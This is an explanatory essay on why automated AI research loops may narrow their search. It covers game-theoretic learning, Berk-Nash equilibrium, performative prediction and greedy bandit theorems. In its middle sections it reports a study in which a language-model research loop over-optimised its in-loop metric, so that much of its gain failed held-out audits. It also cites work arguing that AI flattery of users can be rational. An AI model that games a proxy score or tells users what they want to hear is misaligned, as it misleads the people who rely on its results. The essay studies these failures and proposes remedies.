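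Fudenberg and Levine call the outcomes that can survive in this way "subgame-confirmed" Nash equilibria. In these equilibria, play is also self-confirming in every part of the game that begins one step off the path. Players are right about what would happen if one person deviated, but they can be wrong about what would follow a second deviation. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, in a class of simple games, such outcomes can persist however patient the players become.

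Another of their games resembles a research problem more closely. Three players move in turn, and each can stop or continue. A player who stops gets 1 and the other two get nothing. If all three continue, each gets 2. Suppose the players are three groups in a laboratory. The first could develop a new model architecture, the second could design a training method for it, and the third could run it at full scale.

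The full-scale group would continue if it had the chance, because 2 is better than 1. But the training group wrongly expects the full-scale group to stop, so it would stop first. The architecture group correctly expects this and never starts. If the architecture group experiments by starting anyway, it only confirms that the training group won't cooperate. The training group, which holds the false belief, rarely gets a chance to test it.

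A single researcher who controlled every step could avoid this trap. Fudenberg and Levine assume that witnesses can't arrange the crimes themselves, because a witness who could would control how often he could learn. Similarly, a researcher who controls both the architecture and the training method can treat them as one long trial. So an AI system that chooses whole programmes may be less vulnerable than a chain of agents that each choose one step.

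The long trial may still look like a poor bet. Suppose the new architecture has a one-in-four chance of being better with the right training method, but only one of ten candidate methods would work. Each one-year pilot can test one method, so its chance of success is 2.5%. A laboratory with a discount factor of 0.9 needs a chance of about 9% to justify a pilot, so it would not start.

Accidents can also expose a two-step mistake. If enough crimes happened for unrelated reasons, witnesses would have more opportunities to lie and more reason to find out what happens when they do. *Superstition and Rational Learning* shows that for any given level of patience, the false belief can survive if such accidents are rare enough, and that they have to be rarer when the players are more patient.

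### Reasoning about untried directions

A researcher may be able to correct a false belief without an experiment. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) point out that in an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium, players' beliefs about untried actions can contradict what they know about each other's interests. They propose a stricter concept, "rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium", in which players must expect each other to act in their own interests both on and off the path of play, at least until somebody makes an unexpected move. Players must also expect the others to reason in the same way.

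This would remove the government's mistake in the tax model. Under low redistribution, investing costs a citizen 1 and returns 2. A government that knew those two figures could work out that citizens would invest, and it would switch to low redistribution without testing it first.

Players can also draw conclusions from what others have had a chance to learn. *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015) gives an example in which player 1 can stay out and get 0, or join and get either 1.1 or −0.9, depending on whether player 2 beats player 3 in a guessing game. If players 2 and 3 play only when player 1 joins, they get no practice while player 1 stays out, and player 1 might reasonably fear that player 2 will lose. But if they play each other all the time, whether or not player 1 joins, player 1 can infer without seeing any of their games that they have settled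 into the guessing game's equilibrium, where each wins half the time. Joining is therefore worth 0.1 on average.

It is less clear how to apply this reasoning to research. Nature has no interests from which the laboratory could predict B's success rate, so the refinement by itself rules out none of the laboratory's beliefs about B. To predict that rate, the laboratory would need a theory of what causes projects to succeed.

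Such a theory could let a laboratory use its results in one direction to predict its success in another. Suppose a project in direction A must pass a data-preparation stage, which succeeds 71% of the time, and then a training stage, which succeeds 70% of the time. Together these give the 50% success rate that the laboratory sees. Direction B uses the same training stage but needs no data preparation. A laboratory that records only whether each project succeeded learns nothing about B, but if it also records where each project failed, and knows from the theory that B needs only the training stage, it can predict that B will succeed 70% of the time.

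The prediction assumes that the training stage would work equally well in B. If data preparation was also removing the hardest problems, training will succeed less often without it, and the prediction will repeat the kind of mistake the econometrician made in the Lucas example. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that there is no substitute for understanding causes. They think deep theoretical models can give us confidence about untried policies if there is strong evidence from many places and times that the parameters are constant. Few theories of why machine-learning methods work seem to meet that standard. A wrong theory could even make neglect worse by making a laboratory more confident that B isn't worth trying.

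Theory is also least reliable when a new direction produces a surprise. Dekel and colleagues don't require players to keep trusting their information about an opponent's interests after the opponent does something unexpected, because the surprise suggests that the information was wrong. A surprising result can likewise cast doubt on a theory about research. Suppose a laboratory is 99% sure of its theory, and its first experiment in a new direction gives a result that has a 1% chance if the theory is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the theory is wrong rises from 1% to about 34%, so the laboratory should be much less confident in the theory's prediction for the next step. Theory, like patience, is therefore weaker protection against mistakes two steps away from current practice.

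### When payoffs change

So far, each direction has had a fixed success rate. Rational learners who believe this will eventually stop experimenting, because they learn less and less from each trial. Fudenberg and Levine note that if conditions changed from time to time, it would make sense to keep experimenting indefinitely. Suppose B's success rate has a 10% chance each year of changing to an unrelated value. After seven years, a failure in B is more likely than not to be out of date. A laboratory that understands this will retest directions it once had good reason to drop.

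Learners can also escape from a false belief by accident. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) studies a government that repeatedly estimates the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In the model, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. The public correctly anticipates whatever inflation the government plans, so planned inflation has no effect on unemployment. But because the government plans the same high rate every period, all the variation in its inflation data comes from surprises, which do lower unemployment. The government concludes that higher inflation lowers unemployment and keeps planning a high rate.

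Cho and colleagues call this an "experimentation trap". The government would have to vary planned inflation to discover its mistake, but has no reason to do so unless it already knows about the mistake.

The government escapes because it gives recent data more weight than old data. Occasionally, inflation and unemployment happen to be high together or low together for an unusually long run of periods. This makes the trade-off look weaker, so the government plans lower inflation. That change is accidentally an informative experiment, since unemployment doesn't rise as the old estimates implied it would. The government lowers inflation further, gets more evidence of the same kind, and ends up with inflation close to zero.

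These escapes can happen quite often. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, an online lecture with code, simulates a simple version of the model in which the false belief leads to 5% inflation and the best policy is zero:

| Weight on each new observation | Average periods before the first escape |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16 |
| 2% | 77 |
| 0.5% | 406 |

Every simulated escape went towards low inflation. In a run of 20,000 periods with a weight of 2%, planned inflation was above 4% only a tenth of the time.

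Some evidence also suggests that more sophisticated learners escape sooner. When Cho and colleagues added past inflation and unemployment to the government's model, simulated escapes came faster, even though the additions made no difference in equilibrium. QuantEcon cautions that the theoretical escape rate Cho and colleagues gave for this richer model relied on a shortcut that Williams corrected in 2019, but the simulations don't depend on that shortcut.

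However, the escapes in this model don't last. Once inflation is low, the government gradually rediscovers that surprise inflation lowers unemployment and returns to its old policy. A learner that discounts old data can forget correct lessons as easily as false ones. In earlier simulations by Sims and Chung, the government escaped once and then stayed near the better policy. *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation* traces the difference to the government's initial assumptions about how the economy's parameters drift. A laboratory that wanted to keep its discoveries would therefore need to consider how quickly different kinds of evidence go out of date.

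Research also probably wouldn't supply the accidents needed to correct the neglect. The government can't control inflation perfectly, so its data always contain some variation around the planned rate. A laboratory that avoids a research direction gets no such variation unless it sometimes runs a project there by chance.

Better control can also delay an escape. QuantEcon describes an extension by Ellison and Yates in which the government can see and offset some of the shocks to unemployment. The more shocks it offsets, the more unusual the run of shocks must be before it notices its mistake. By analogy, a laboratory that filters out strange proposals and tightly controls its experiments might be more productive from day to day but less likely to discover a neglected direction by chance.

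### Cheap experiments

If AI makes trials easy enough to run, a laboratory may not need much patience, theory or luck, because it can test the directions it doubts. Whether this works depends on how many trials the laboratory needs.

Suppose the laboratory knows that A succeeds 50% of the time and wants to find out whether B is better. If B's true rate is 70%, the laboratory needs about 47 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate. A laboratory that runs 1,000 projects a year and spends 5% of them on exploration has 50 trials a year, enough to test one direction. Testing 40 neglected directions would take nearly 40 years.

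The testing would still be worthwhile. If the laboratory expects each direction to succeed 40% of the time, it expects to lose 0.1 successes per trial, or 188 over the whole programme. A single direction that succeeds 70% of the time would add 190 successes a year across the other 950 projects. So about a year of using one such direction would make up for the expected loss from testing all 40.

If AI makes trials ten times cheaper, the same budget pays for 500 a year, and the 40 years become about four. But smaller improvements take far more trials to detect:

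| True success rate of each better direction | Trials per direction | Years to test 40 directions at 50 trials a year | Years at 500 trials a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 38 | 4 |
| 60% | 194 | 155 | 16 |
| 55% | 783 | 626 | 63 |

A capable researcher wouldn't give every direction the same number of trials, because it can often drop a weak one early. Suppose each of the 40 directions succeeds either 70% or 30% of the time, and the laboratory stops testing a direction once its successes and failures differ by four. This takes about nine trials on average, and the laboratory reaches the wrong conclusion only 3% of the time. It could test all 40 directions in about seven and a half years at 50 trials a year, or nine months at 500.

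Thompson sampling is a standard way to make such decisions continuously. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each direction's success rate. Before each project, it draws a value from each distribution and picks the direction with the highest draw. It then updates that direction's distribution with the result. The chance of picking a direction therefore matches the learner's current probability that the direction is the best one. Uncertain directions get many trials at first, and weak ones get fewer as evidence against them accumulates.

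Another approach is optimism under uncertainty, in which the learner judges each direction by the highest success rate that is still plausible. If B has succeeded in four of ten projects, the upper limit of a rough 95% margin of error is about 70%, so an optimistic learner prefers B to A. If B has succeeded in 40 of 100, the upper limit is just under 50%, and the learner prefers A. Common versions slowly widen the margin for directions the learner hasn't tried recently, so the learner never permanently abandons a direction.

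Both methods can correct a mistaken belief, but Thompson sampling may take a very long time if the learner holds the belief firmly. Suppose the learner starts with an estimate of 40% for B. If that estimate carries the weight of ten past projects, the draw for B will exceed A's 50% about a quarter of the time. If it carries the weight of 100 projects, this will happen about 2% of the time, which still gives B around 20 of 1,000 trials a year. With the weight of 1,000 projects, the draw for B will practically never exceed 50%. So developers who use Thompson sampling would have to make sure the system isn't overconfident about directions it has never tried.

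AI may not make trials cheaper for the directions that most need them. AI agents can reduce the labour of writing code and running an experiment, but testing a direction that works only at large scale still takes a lot of computing power. AI could also produce new ideas as fast as it produces trials. If the laboratory can run ten times as many trials but has ten times as many directions to test, testing them all takes as long as before.

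Combinations of directions would take even longer to test. If a direction works only when combined with another untested one, the laboratory has to test pairs, and 40 directions make 780 of them. Running 47 trials on each pair would take about 730 years at 50 trials a year, or about 73 years at 500. Stopping early on weak pairs would shorten this considerably, but the laboratory would probably still need a theory to choose which pairs to try first.

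## The view that the narrowing seen in AI research has other causes

People who hold this view accept that automated research systems narrow their search, but doubt that self-confirming equilibrium is the reason. In such an equilibrium, a system is right about the work it pursues, and a fair trial of the neglected direction would show its true value. But a system can also narrow its search because it overrates its current work or misinterprets its results, or because neglecting a direction makes that direction worse.

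### A research loop that narrowed

In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models improve machine-learning code over hundreds of attempts and measured how varied the attempts were. In each attempt, a model proposes a change to the code, and software runs the changed code for up to five minutes on one graphics processor. The software keeps the change if a score improves by more than a noise threshold. The model then receives a summary of earlier attempts and proposes another change.

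Claude Opus 4.7 made the proposals in the main experiments. It was not an outcome-trained AI researcher, because nobody retrained it on the results, but past successes could still influence its later proposals through the summary. It worked on four tasks: pretraining a small language model, teaching another to follow instructions, training a third on school maths problems, and improving the prompts for a fourth.

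He and colleagues measured variety in several ways, including:

- surface diversity, which is how much the text of the code changes differs between pairs of the 20 most recently accepted changes;
- semantic clusters, which are groups of changes with similar purposes, based on a one-sentence description of each change;
- mechanism entropy, which is how evenly recent changes are spread over nine categories, such as optimiser settings, architecture and data.

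They also scored the improved code with three metrics. The in-loop metric determines whether the loop keeps a change. In the maths task, it is accuracy on a set of school maths problems. The audit metric tests related abilities on different data, such as science questions and harder maths. The proposing model has no access to it, and the basic loop doesn't use it. The researchers calculate the blind metric once, after the run ends, on another dataset that no part of any loop reads.

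Over 500 iterations, surface diversity stayed flat while the number of semantic clusters fell by 50 to 70%. The model kept editing different lines of code, but increasingly for the same few purposes. By iteration 200 of the pretraining task, 74% of accepted changes adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings. In one run, the loop raised the number of warm-up steps from 200 to 240 at iteration 257, then lowered it to 220 at iteration 289.

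By iteration 300, the in-loop gains were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on the audit metric. In the maths task, for example, accuracy on the in-loop problems rose by 11.7 percentage points, from 31.2% to 42.9%, while accuracy on the two audit benchmarks rose by only 4.5 and 4.4 points.

### Over-optimising a proxy

The in-loop metric is a proxy for what the developers want. A loop that keeps whatever raises the metric will keep some changes that improve the model and others that improve only the score. As the easy real improvements run out, changes that improve only the score may make up more of what it keeps.

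He et al. tested whether gains on the audit benchmarks are smaller simply because those benchmarks test somewhat different abilities. They used changes whose value they already knew. For 12 changes from published training recipes, an average of 93% of the in-loop gain carried over to the audit metric, compared with 11% for eight changes they had designed to improve only the in-loop score. The audit benchmarks can therefore detect a real improvement.

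They also ran a loop that picked its changes at random from a fixed list of the model's proposals from the first iteration. Its in-loop gains were about half as large as the basic loop's, but 74 to 81% of them carried over to the audit. Multiplying in-loop gains by the share that carried over gives audit gains 81% to 98% as large as the basic loop's, depending on the task. So most of the extra score the basic loop gained by learning from its results was not real improvement.

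### Widening the search

He and colleagues propose a remedy called Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling, which adds three steps to the loop:

1. The model makes several proposals at a time, and the loop favours those in categories that are rare among recently accepted changes.
2. The loop rejects a proposal if its description is too similar to that of any of the last 200 accepted changes.
3. Every ten iterations, the loop compares the in-loop gain with the audit gain. If the gap is too large, it restores the last version of the code with an acceptable gap.

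The table shows averages over the four tasks after 300 iterations. The last column gives the fall in semantic clusters from an early stage of the run to the end.

| Version of the loop | In-loop gain (basic loop = 100) | Share of gain that carries over to the blind metric | Fall in semantic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | 41% | 68% |
| Steps 1 and 2 (more variety) | 98.6 | 67% | 28% |
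| Step 3 (audit check) | 95.3 | 62% | 55% |
| All three steps | 98.3 | 74% | 21% |

The full remedy barely lowered the score on the in-loop metric, and much more of the gain was real. Just making the model's proposals more random, by raising its sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, had little effect on either problem.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, estimates of current work are accurate but a better option is left untried. The basic loop does not show this combination, whether its payoff is the in-loop score or real ability. Measured by in-loop score, its estimates of the changes it was making were accurate, but there is little sign that it left better ones untried, because a much wider search scored slightly lower. Measured by real ability, it did leave better changes untried, but its estimates of the current ones were also at least double their real value.

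A defender of the concept could correctly reply that the loop had no access to the held-out scores, so none of its data contradicted its judgment. Some versions of the theory also let players see only part of their results. The practical problem still differs from the one in the A and B example, where a laboratory that tried B would see that B was better. Here, the versions with more variety produced better code, but their in-loop scores did not reflect this.

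These experiments were small. The models being improved had 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and most configurations had only three runs per task. Single runs at larger settings gave no sign that the problem goes away. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the results on the instruction task were about the same. When the loop ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 300, the share of the gain that carried over to the audit metric fell from 46% to 31%. But all of these loops chose among five-minute code changes, and choosing between whole research programmes could work quite differently.

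### A wrong family of models

The loop never saw its real payoff, but a learner can also see its real payoffs and misinterpret them. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study players who consider only a limited family of models of the world, which may not include the true one. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium:

1. the player's strategy is the best one given its belief;
2. its belief includes only the models in its family that best fit the results of that strategy.

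For a single player with no private information, the misfit of a model θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) · E[ln(Q(y|x) / Q_θ(y|x))]

Here σ(x) is how often the player chooses action x, Q(y|x) is the true probability of result y after that action, and Q_θ(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. The misfit is zero if the model is exactly right about every action the player takes. Actions the player never takes have no weight, so its beliefs about them can be wrong, as in self-confirming equilibrium. Unlike in that equilibrium, the player will also be wrong about actions it does take if no model in the family has a misfit of zero.

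In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so average revenue is 68 and 20 respectively. The monopolist assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. The true line starts at 42 and falls by 4 for each unit of price, but the monopolist considers only starting points between 33 and 40 and falls between 3 and 3.5.

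If the seller always charged 2, its best-fitting line would predict revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so it would want to switch. If it always charged 10, its best-fitting lines would predict much more revenue at 2, so it would want to switch back. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the other. Its best-fitting line then predicts revenue of about 67 at both prices, so it has no reason to prefer either. It keeps expecting to sell nearly 7 units at 10, however many times it sells only about 2.

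Esponda and Pouzo prove that when the family of models that agents consider includes the true one, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium. If the family leaves out the true model, agents can stay mistaken even if they experiment constantly, so exploration may not correct the neglect of a research direction as it would in a bandit problem.

Suppose direction B succeeds 30% of the time in small projects and 70% in large ones, while A succeeds 50% of the time at any size. A laboratory assumes that size makes no difference. It has a fixed budget for testing B and runs nine small projects for every large one. Its best-fitting estimate for B is 34%, and more tests in the same proportions will leave it there. The laboratory already has the evidence that B is better at large scale, but it averages that evidence away. (A strict Berk-Nash player would stop testing a direction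 it rated so low, so the fixed budget is an extra assumption.)

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the theory to flattery by AI systems, not to the choice of research. It argues that an agent with a wrong model can find it rational to tell users what they want to hear, even when honesty is the better policy.

### Directions that are poor because they are neglected

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. If a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's records will then seem to support its prediction.

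Something similar could happen in research. Suppose a laboratory that runs a single project in B has a 20% chance of success, because it lacks the necessary tools and experience. Its success rate in B rises steadily as it puts a larger share of its projects there, reaching 70% when all of them are in B. Projects in A still succeed half the time. A laboratory working on A will be right to expect a trial of B to go badly, and B will match A only once it has 60% of the laboratory's projects.

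The laboratory might still be in a self-confirming equilibrium, but its false belief would concern a much larger action. If it thinks that B would stay at 20% however much it invested, it is wrong about something it has never tried. But if it knows that B could reach 70% and that other laboratories would have to build most of the tools, it has no false belief to correct and faces a coordination problem.

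Feedback can also work against a prediction. If many laboratories choose A because of the same prediction, they may use up its easier problems and make B relatively more attractive.

Perdomo and colleagues study what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its predictions helped produce. They call a model "performatively stable" if retraining gives the same model back. Retraining converges to a stable model if the model's influence on the data is small enough and the measure of error is well behaved. However, a different model may have a smaller error on the data that it would help produce.

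More recent work suggests that this kind of feedback doesn't always hide a direction's quality. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that each outcome depends partly on something the model can't influence, such as the intrinsic quality of a video or, by analogy, of a research direction. In the simplest version, the average outcome is αf* + βf, where f* is the intrinsic quality, f is the model's current prediction, and α and β set the strength of each. Retraining then gives a new prediction of

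(αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

where δ is a penalty on large predictions that the developer chooses.

Suppose B's success rate is 35% plus half of whatever rating the laboratory gives it, because better-rated projects get more support. With a rating of 40%, B succeeds 55% of the time. If the laboratory then raises the rating to 55%, B succeeds 62.5% of the time, and with continued retraining the rating approaches 70%. The rating converges without a penalty because β is below 1. Hardt proves that with a large enough penalty, the predictions end up proportional to intrinsic quality even when the feedback is much stronger.

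The proof requires every kind of option to keep appearing in the data, however rarely. A wholly neglected direction never appears, so retraining can't correct its rating. The lack of any results, which is the problem that self-confirming equilibrium describes, may therefore be a bigger obstacle than feedback from ratings to results.

### Forecasting research or steering it

Some AI systems are built to predict which discoveries scientists will make next or which ideas they will find interesting. Developers usually judge these systems by their accuracy. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi argues in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that this is a mistake, because a system that is useful to scientists will influence what they work on, so its predictions partly cause the results that people use to check them.

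He distinguishes five possible effects. A system might:

- speed up work that scientists would have done anyway;
- lead them to worthwhile work they would have missed;
- lead them to work that isn't worth doing;
- discourage worthwhile work;
- discourage work that isn't worth doing.

A neglected direction would be a case of discouraging worthwhile work, which Khosrowi calls "foreclosure".

We can't tell from a system's accuracy which of these is happening. Suppose a system predicts that scientists will publish on ten particular ideas next year. If funders read the list and support those ideas, all ten may appear in print, whether or not they were the best ones available. Developers can rule out this influence by testing a system on discoveries made before it existed, but such a test shows only that the system can predict what scientists did without it.

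A system could even become more accurate by having more influence on what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast. Suppose the chance of an event is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Repeated retraining leads to a forecast of about 77%, and the event then happens about 77% of the time. But a forecast of 90% has a smaller average squared error (0.170 against 0.179). It raises the true chance to 80%, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the 10-point overestimate adds. By the same logic, developers who select research-predicting systems for their accuracy in use might favour those with more influence on research.

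Khosrowi also objects to treating likely research as worthwhile research. Two ideas may be likely to appear together in a paper because well-funded groups work on both, whether or not combining them is worthwhile. Some developers try to correct for this by recommending promising work that scientists would probably miss. He replies that an idea isn't worthwhile just because it is unlikely either, so developers need a separate standard for what is worthwhile.

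This argument is mainly about what could happen. Khosrowi says adoption of such systems is still largely speculative, and he calls for simulations and experiments to measure their effects. One possible experiment would give the recommendations to a random half of a set of research groups and compare what the two halves discover.

### How to tell the accounts apart

In the table, a "well-run trial" means running enough projects in the neglected direction, at a realistic scale and with held-out measures, to estimate its success rate.

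| Account | Are on-path predictions right on held-out measures? | Are off-path beliefs right? | Does choosing a direction change its payoff? | What would one well-run trial of the neglected direction show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Yes | No, the direction is underrated | No | It beats the current direction, which corrects the belief |
| Over-optimised proxy | No, current work is overrated | Possibly | No | It may beat the current direction on held-out measures but not on the in-loop metric |
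| Wrong family of models (Berk-Nash) | Often not | Often not | No | It does better than expected, but the learner may average the result away |
| Performative feedback | Yes | Yes for a small trial, perhaps not for a large commitment | Yes | It does as badly as expected, because it lacks support |

Testing for an over-optimised proxy requires the least effort, because a laboratory can rescore work it has already done. In the loops that He and colleagues studied, this test alone would have revealed a serious problem. A poor result from a trial of B is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that B is a bad direction or that B needs more investment than a trial provides.

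People who expect lasting neglect can reply that several of these causes may operate at once. Suppose research direction A succeeds 50% of the time and direction B 70%, but a misleading score makes A appear to succeed 80% of the time. The laboratory would then neglect B even if it rated B correctly. If it also underrates B at 40%, correcting the score lowers its estimate of A to 50%, which is still higher than its estimate of B. The laboratory still doesn't try B and is then in a self-confirming equilibrium.

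He and colleagues also attribute their results to a combination of causes. They suggest that the proposing model starts out strongly biased toward familiar kinds of change, such as adjusting the learning rate. The loop then tends to accept small, reliable changes over structural ones, which may gain more on average but often fail. Finally, the summary of accepted changes makes the model more likely to propose similar ones. Rejecting a promising but risky kind of change after a few failures is much like the hot stove effect, and it would happen even if the score were perfectly accurate. The results fit this explanation fairly well. The audit check made the gains more real, but the number of semantic clusters still fell by 55%, so better measurement didn't restore most of the lost variety.

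One cause of narrowing can also lead to another. If a laboratory wrongly neglects B for ten years, nobody there builds tools for it or learns how to work on it. By then, the first few projects in B might do worse than A, even though they would have done better ten years earlier.

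## Whether results in one direction reveal the value of another

A laboratory can neglect a better research direction forever only if the results it sees are consistent with its current direction being the best. In the A and B example, the results were always consistent with this, because A's success rate was unrelated to B's. Real research directions share tools, data and underlying causes, so results in one are often evidence about another. People who expect neglect to last think this evidence is usually too weak to expose a mistake, while people who expect researchers to correct themselves think it is often strong enough.

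Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, proved an exact condition for when a greedy learner, which never explores, will still find the best option and when it can get stuck on a worse one.

### The theorem

In their basic model, a learner chooses repeatedly among K options. A reward function f gives the average payoff of each option, between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't know the true function, f*, but it knows a class F of functions that includes f*. This class represents everything the learner knows in advance about how the payoffs are related. If F includes every conceivable function, one option's payoff reveals nothing about another's. If F is smaller, some combinations of payoffs are impossible, and results from one option can rule out values for the others.

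The learner starts with some warm-up data, which are results from options that somebody else chose. It then repeats three steps:

1. It finds the function in F that best fits all the results so far, by least squares: f_t = argmin Σₛ (f(aₛ) − rₛ)², where aₛ is the option in round s and rₛ is the payoff.
2. It chooses the option that has the highest payoff under f_t.
3. It observes a noisy payoff from that option and adds it to the data.

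Slivkins and colleagues judge the learner by its regret, the total payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best option. A learner stuck on the wrong option loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to time. They count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than that, which means its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Whether the learner succeeds depends on a property they call self-identifiability. A problem is self-identifiable if, for every inferior option, knowing that option's exact average payoff would be enough to show that it is inferior. Otherwise, F contains at least one decoy. A decoy is a false account of all the payoffs that is right about the option it recommends. Formally, it is a function f_dec whose best option, a_dec, satisfies

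f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*)

where a* is the option that is really best.

For a finite class F in which every function has a single best option, the theorem has two parts:

- If there is no decoy, the expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t), whatever the warm-up data. T₀ is the number of warm-up rounds. Γ is the smallest amount by which any other function in F differs from f* on an option where the two disagree.
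- If there is a decoy and the warm-up data contain one result per option, there is a positive probability that the learner chooses a_dec in every later round.

Logarithmic growth is very slow. Between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, log t only doubles.

The proof of the first part shows that the learner can't choose an inferior option too many times. Once the learner has chosen it enough times, the option's average result is very close to its true payoff. Any function that gives the option a different payoff is then off by at least about Γ/2 on many results, so it fits the data worse than f* does. The best-fitting function must therefore give the option its true payoff. By self-identifiability, the option is inferior under every such function, so the learner doesn't choose it.

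The proof of the second part combines two chance events. In the first, the warm-up results for all the other options fall close to the values the decoy assigns them. In the second, the average result from a_dec stays close to its true payoff in every later round. The decoy's value for a_dec is correct, so if both events occur, the decoy remains the best fit forever. The events are independent because they involve results from different options, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both occur.

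The theorem also explains the difference between overrating and underrating that Fudenberg and Levine emphasised. In an example from Slivkins and colleagues, one option always has a mean payoff of 1, and the other has a mean of either 2 or 0.5. (They relax the upper limit of 1 here.) A learner that believes the second mean is 2 when it is really 0.5 tries that option and finds out, but one that believes it is 0.5 when it is really 2 chooses the option worth 1 and gets what it expected. The same background knowledge can therefore protect a learner against overrating an option but not against underrating it.

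A greedy learner's success is little evidence that its method is good. Slivkins and colleagues show that in a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm succeeds if it stops choosing an option once the data establish the option's payoff and show that the option is inferior. An AI system that did well without exploring might therefore just have faced easy problems.

### An example with three directions

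Suppose a laboratory can choose among directions A, B and C, and considers only two accounts of their success rates possible:

| Direction | Truth | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 30% |

If a laboratory believes the decoy, it chooses A and sees A succeed half the time. Both accounts predict that success rate, so the laboratory can't tell them apart, however many projects it runs in A.

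The laboratory's chance of starting with the wrong account depends on how much warm-up data it has. Under least squares, it believes the decoy if B's success rate in those data is below 55%, which is halfway between 40% and 70%. The chance of this is 30% with one warm-up project in B, 15% with 10, and about 1% with 50. The total risk is somewhat higher, because a laboratory that starts in B could still have a bad run there and switch to A.

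In larger problems, the risk of getting stuck may be tiny. The theorem guarantees only that it is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), with Γ now measured from the decoy, and Slivkins and colleagues say that it could be quite low. However, the guarantee can also be far below the real risk. With the normally distributed noise of variance 1 that they assume, a laboratory with one warm-up result per direction would start with the decoy 44% of the time. If we ignore the unspecified constant, the guarantee for this example is about one in 300 trillion. So we can use the theorem to tell when permanent neglect is possible, but not how often to expect it.

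Now suppose the laboratory also knows that the success rates of A and B add up to 1.2. It might know this if A and B were two methods for the same set of problems, and theory showed that every problem can be solved by at least one of them and 20% can be solved by both. The decoy's rates for A and B add up to only 0.9, so the laboratory can rule it out. Once it sees A succeed half the time, it can work out that B would succeed 70% of the time, and it switches to B without exploring it first.

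No other decoy can replace it. Any account that gives the correct value for A must put B at 70%, so it can't recommend A. An account that recommended C at 30% would have to put both A and B below 30%, so their sum would be less than 60%, which is too low.

The laboratory doesn't need to know the exact sum. If it knows only that the two rates add up to more than 100%, seeing A at 50% still implies that B is better. But knowing only that they add up to at least 90% isn't enough, because B could then be as low as 40%.

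A laboratory's belief about the sum also has to be true. If it wrongly believed the sum was 0.9, it would deduce from A's results that B succeeds 40% of the time. The theorem would not apply, because the laboratory's class F would exclude the truth.

### Decoys and self-confirming equilibrium

A decoy describes a self-confirming equilibrium with one actor. The learner believes f_dec, and a_dec is its best response to that belief. The belief is correct about a_dec, the only option whose results the learner continues to see. This connection is an inference from comparing the definitions and is not stated in the bandit paper or in Fudenberg and Levine's work.

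If it is right, each theory supplies something the other lacks. Self-confirming equilibrium describes a situation in which a learner could remain, and the theorem shows that bad luck can lead a greedy learner there from fairly collected data. The basic equilibrium concept allows almost any belief about untried actions, whereas a decoy has to belong to the class F. The class therefore limits what a reasonable learner can believe about how nature would respond to untried actions, just as knowledge of an opponent's interests limits what it can believe about how that opponent would respond.

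Slivkins and colleagues extend the theorem to learners that see other information besides their payoff. A decoy must then correctly predict all of that information for the option it recommends, so richer records, such as a log of where each project failed, allow fewer decoys.

The other extension covers infinite classes of functions, where the proven result is slightly weaker. Here the best-fitting function can keep changing while the learner's choice stays the same. By analogy, an AI researcher might revise its beliefs after every project and still never leave its current direction. Frequent updates therefore wouldn't be evidence that it had escaped a decoy.

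### Which kinds of knowledge rule out decoys

Knowing the sum is unusually helpful. Slivkins and colleagues checked several types of background knowledge common in the bandit literature and found that most leave decoys in almost every case.

In a linear bandit, each option is a list of features, and its payoff is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a training method involves three design choices, each with two settings scored +1 and −1. The true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the best combination sets all three to +1 and pays 0.6. The laboratory currently sets the third to −1 and gets 0.4. It would also expect 0.4 if the weights were 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1:

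| Combination | True payoff | Payoff under the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Current (third choice at −1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All three at +1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The laboratory knows the exact form of the payoff function and lacks only three numbers. But from the results of one combination, it can learn only the sum of the three effects, and many different sets of values give the same sum.

A Lipschitz bandit assumes less. The learner knows only that the payoffs of any two options differ by no more than the distance between them, so similar options have similar payoffs. If A succeeds 50% of the time and B is 0.3 away from A, B's success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The laboratory can always believe that success rates fall in every direction from A as fast as this limit allows. In the discretised problems that Slivkins and colleagues analyse, every inferior option with a payoff above zero can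 therefore be a decoy option.

This is worrying for research because knowledge about untried directions often takes this form. Researchers may be fairly confident that a similar method will give similar results, but have no formula for predicting whether the results will be better or worse.

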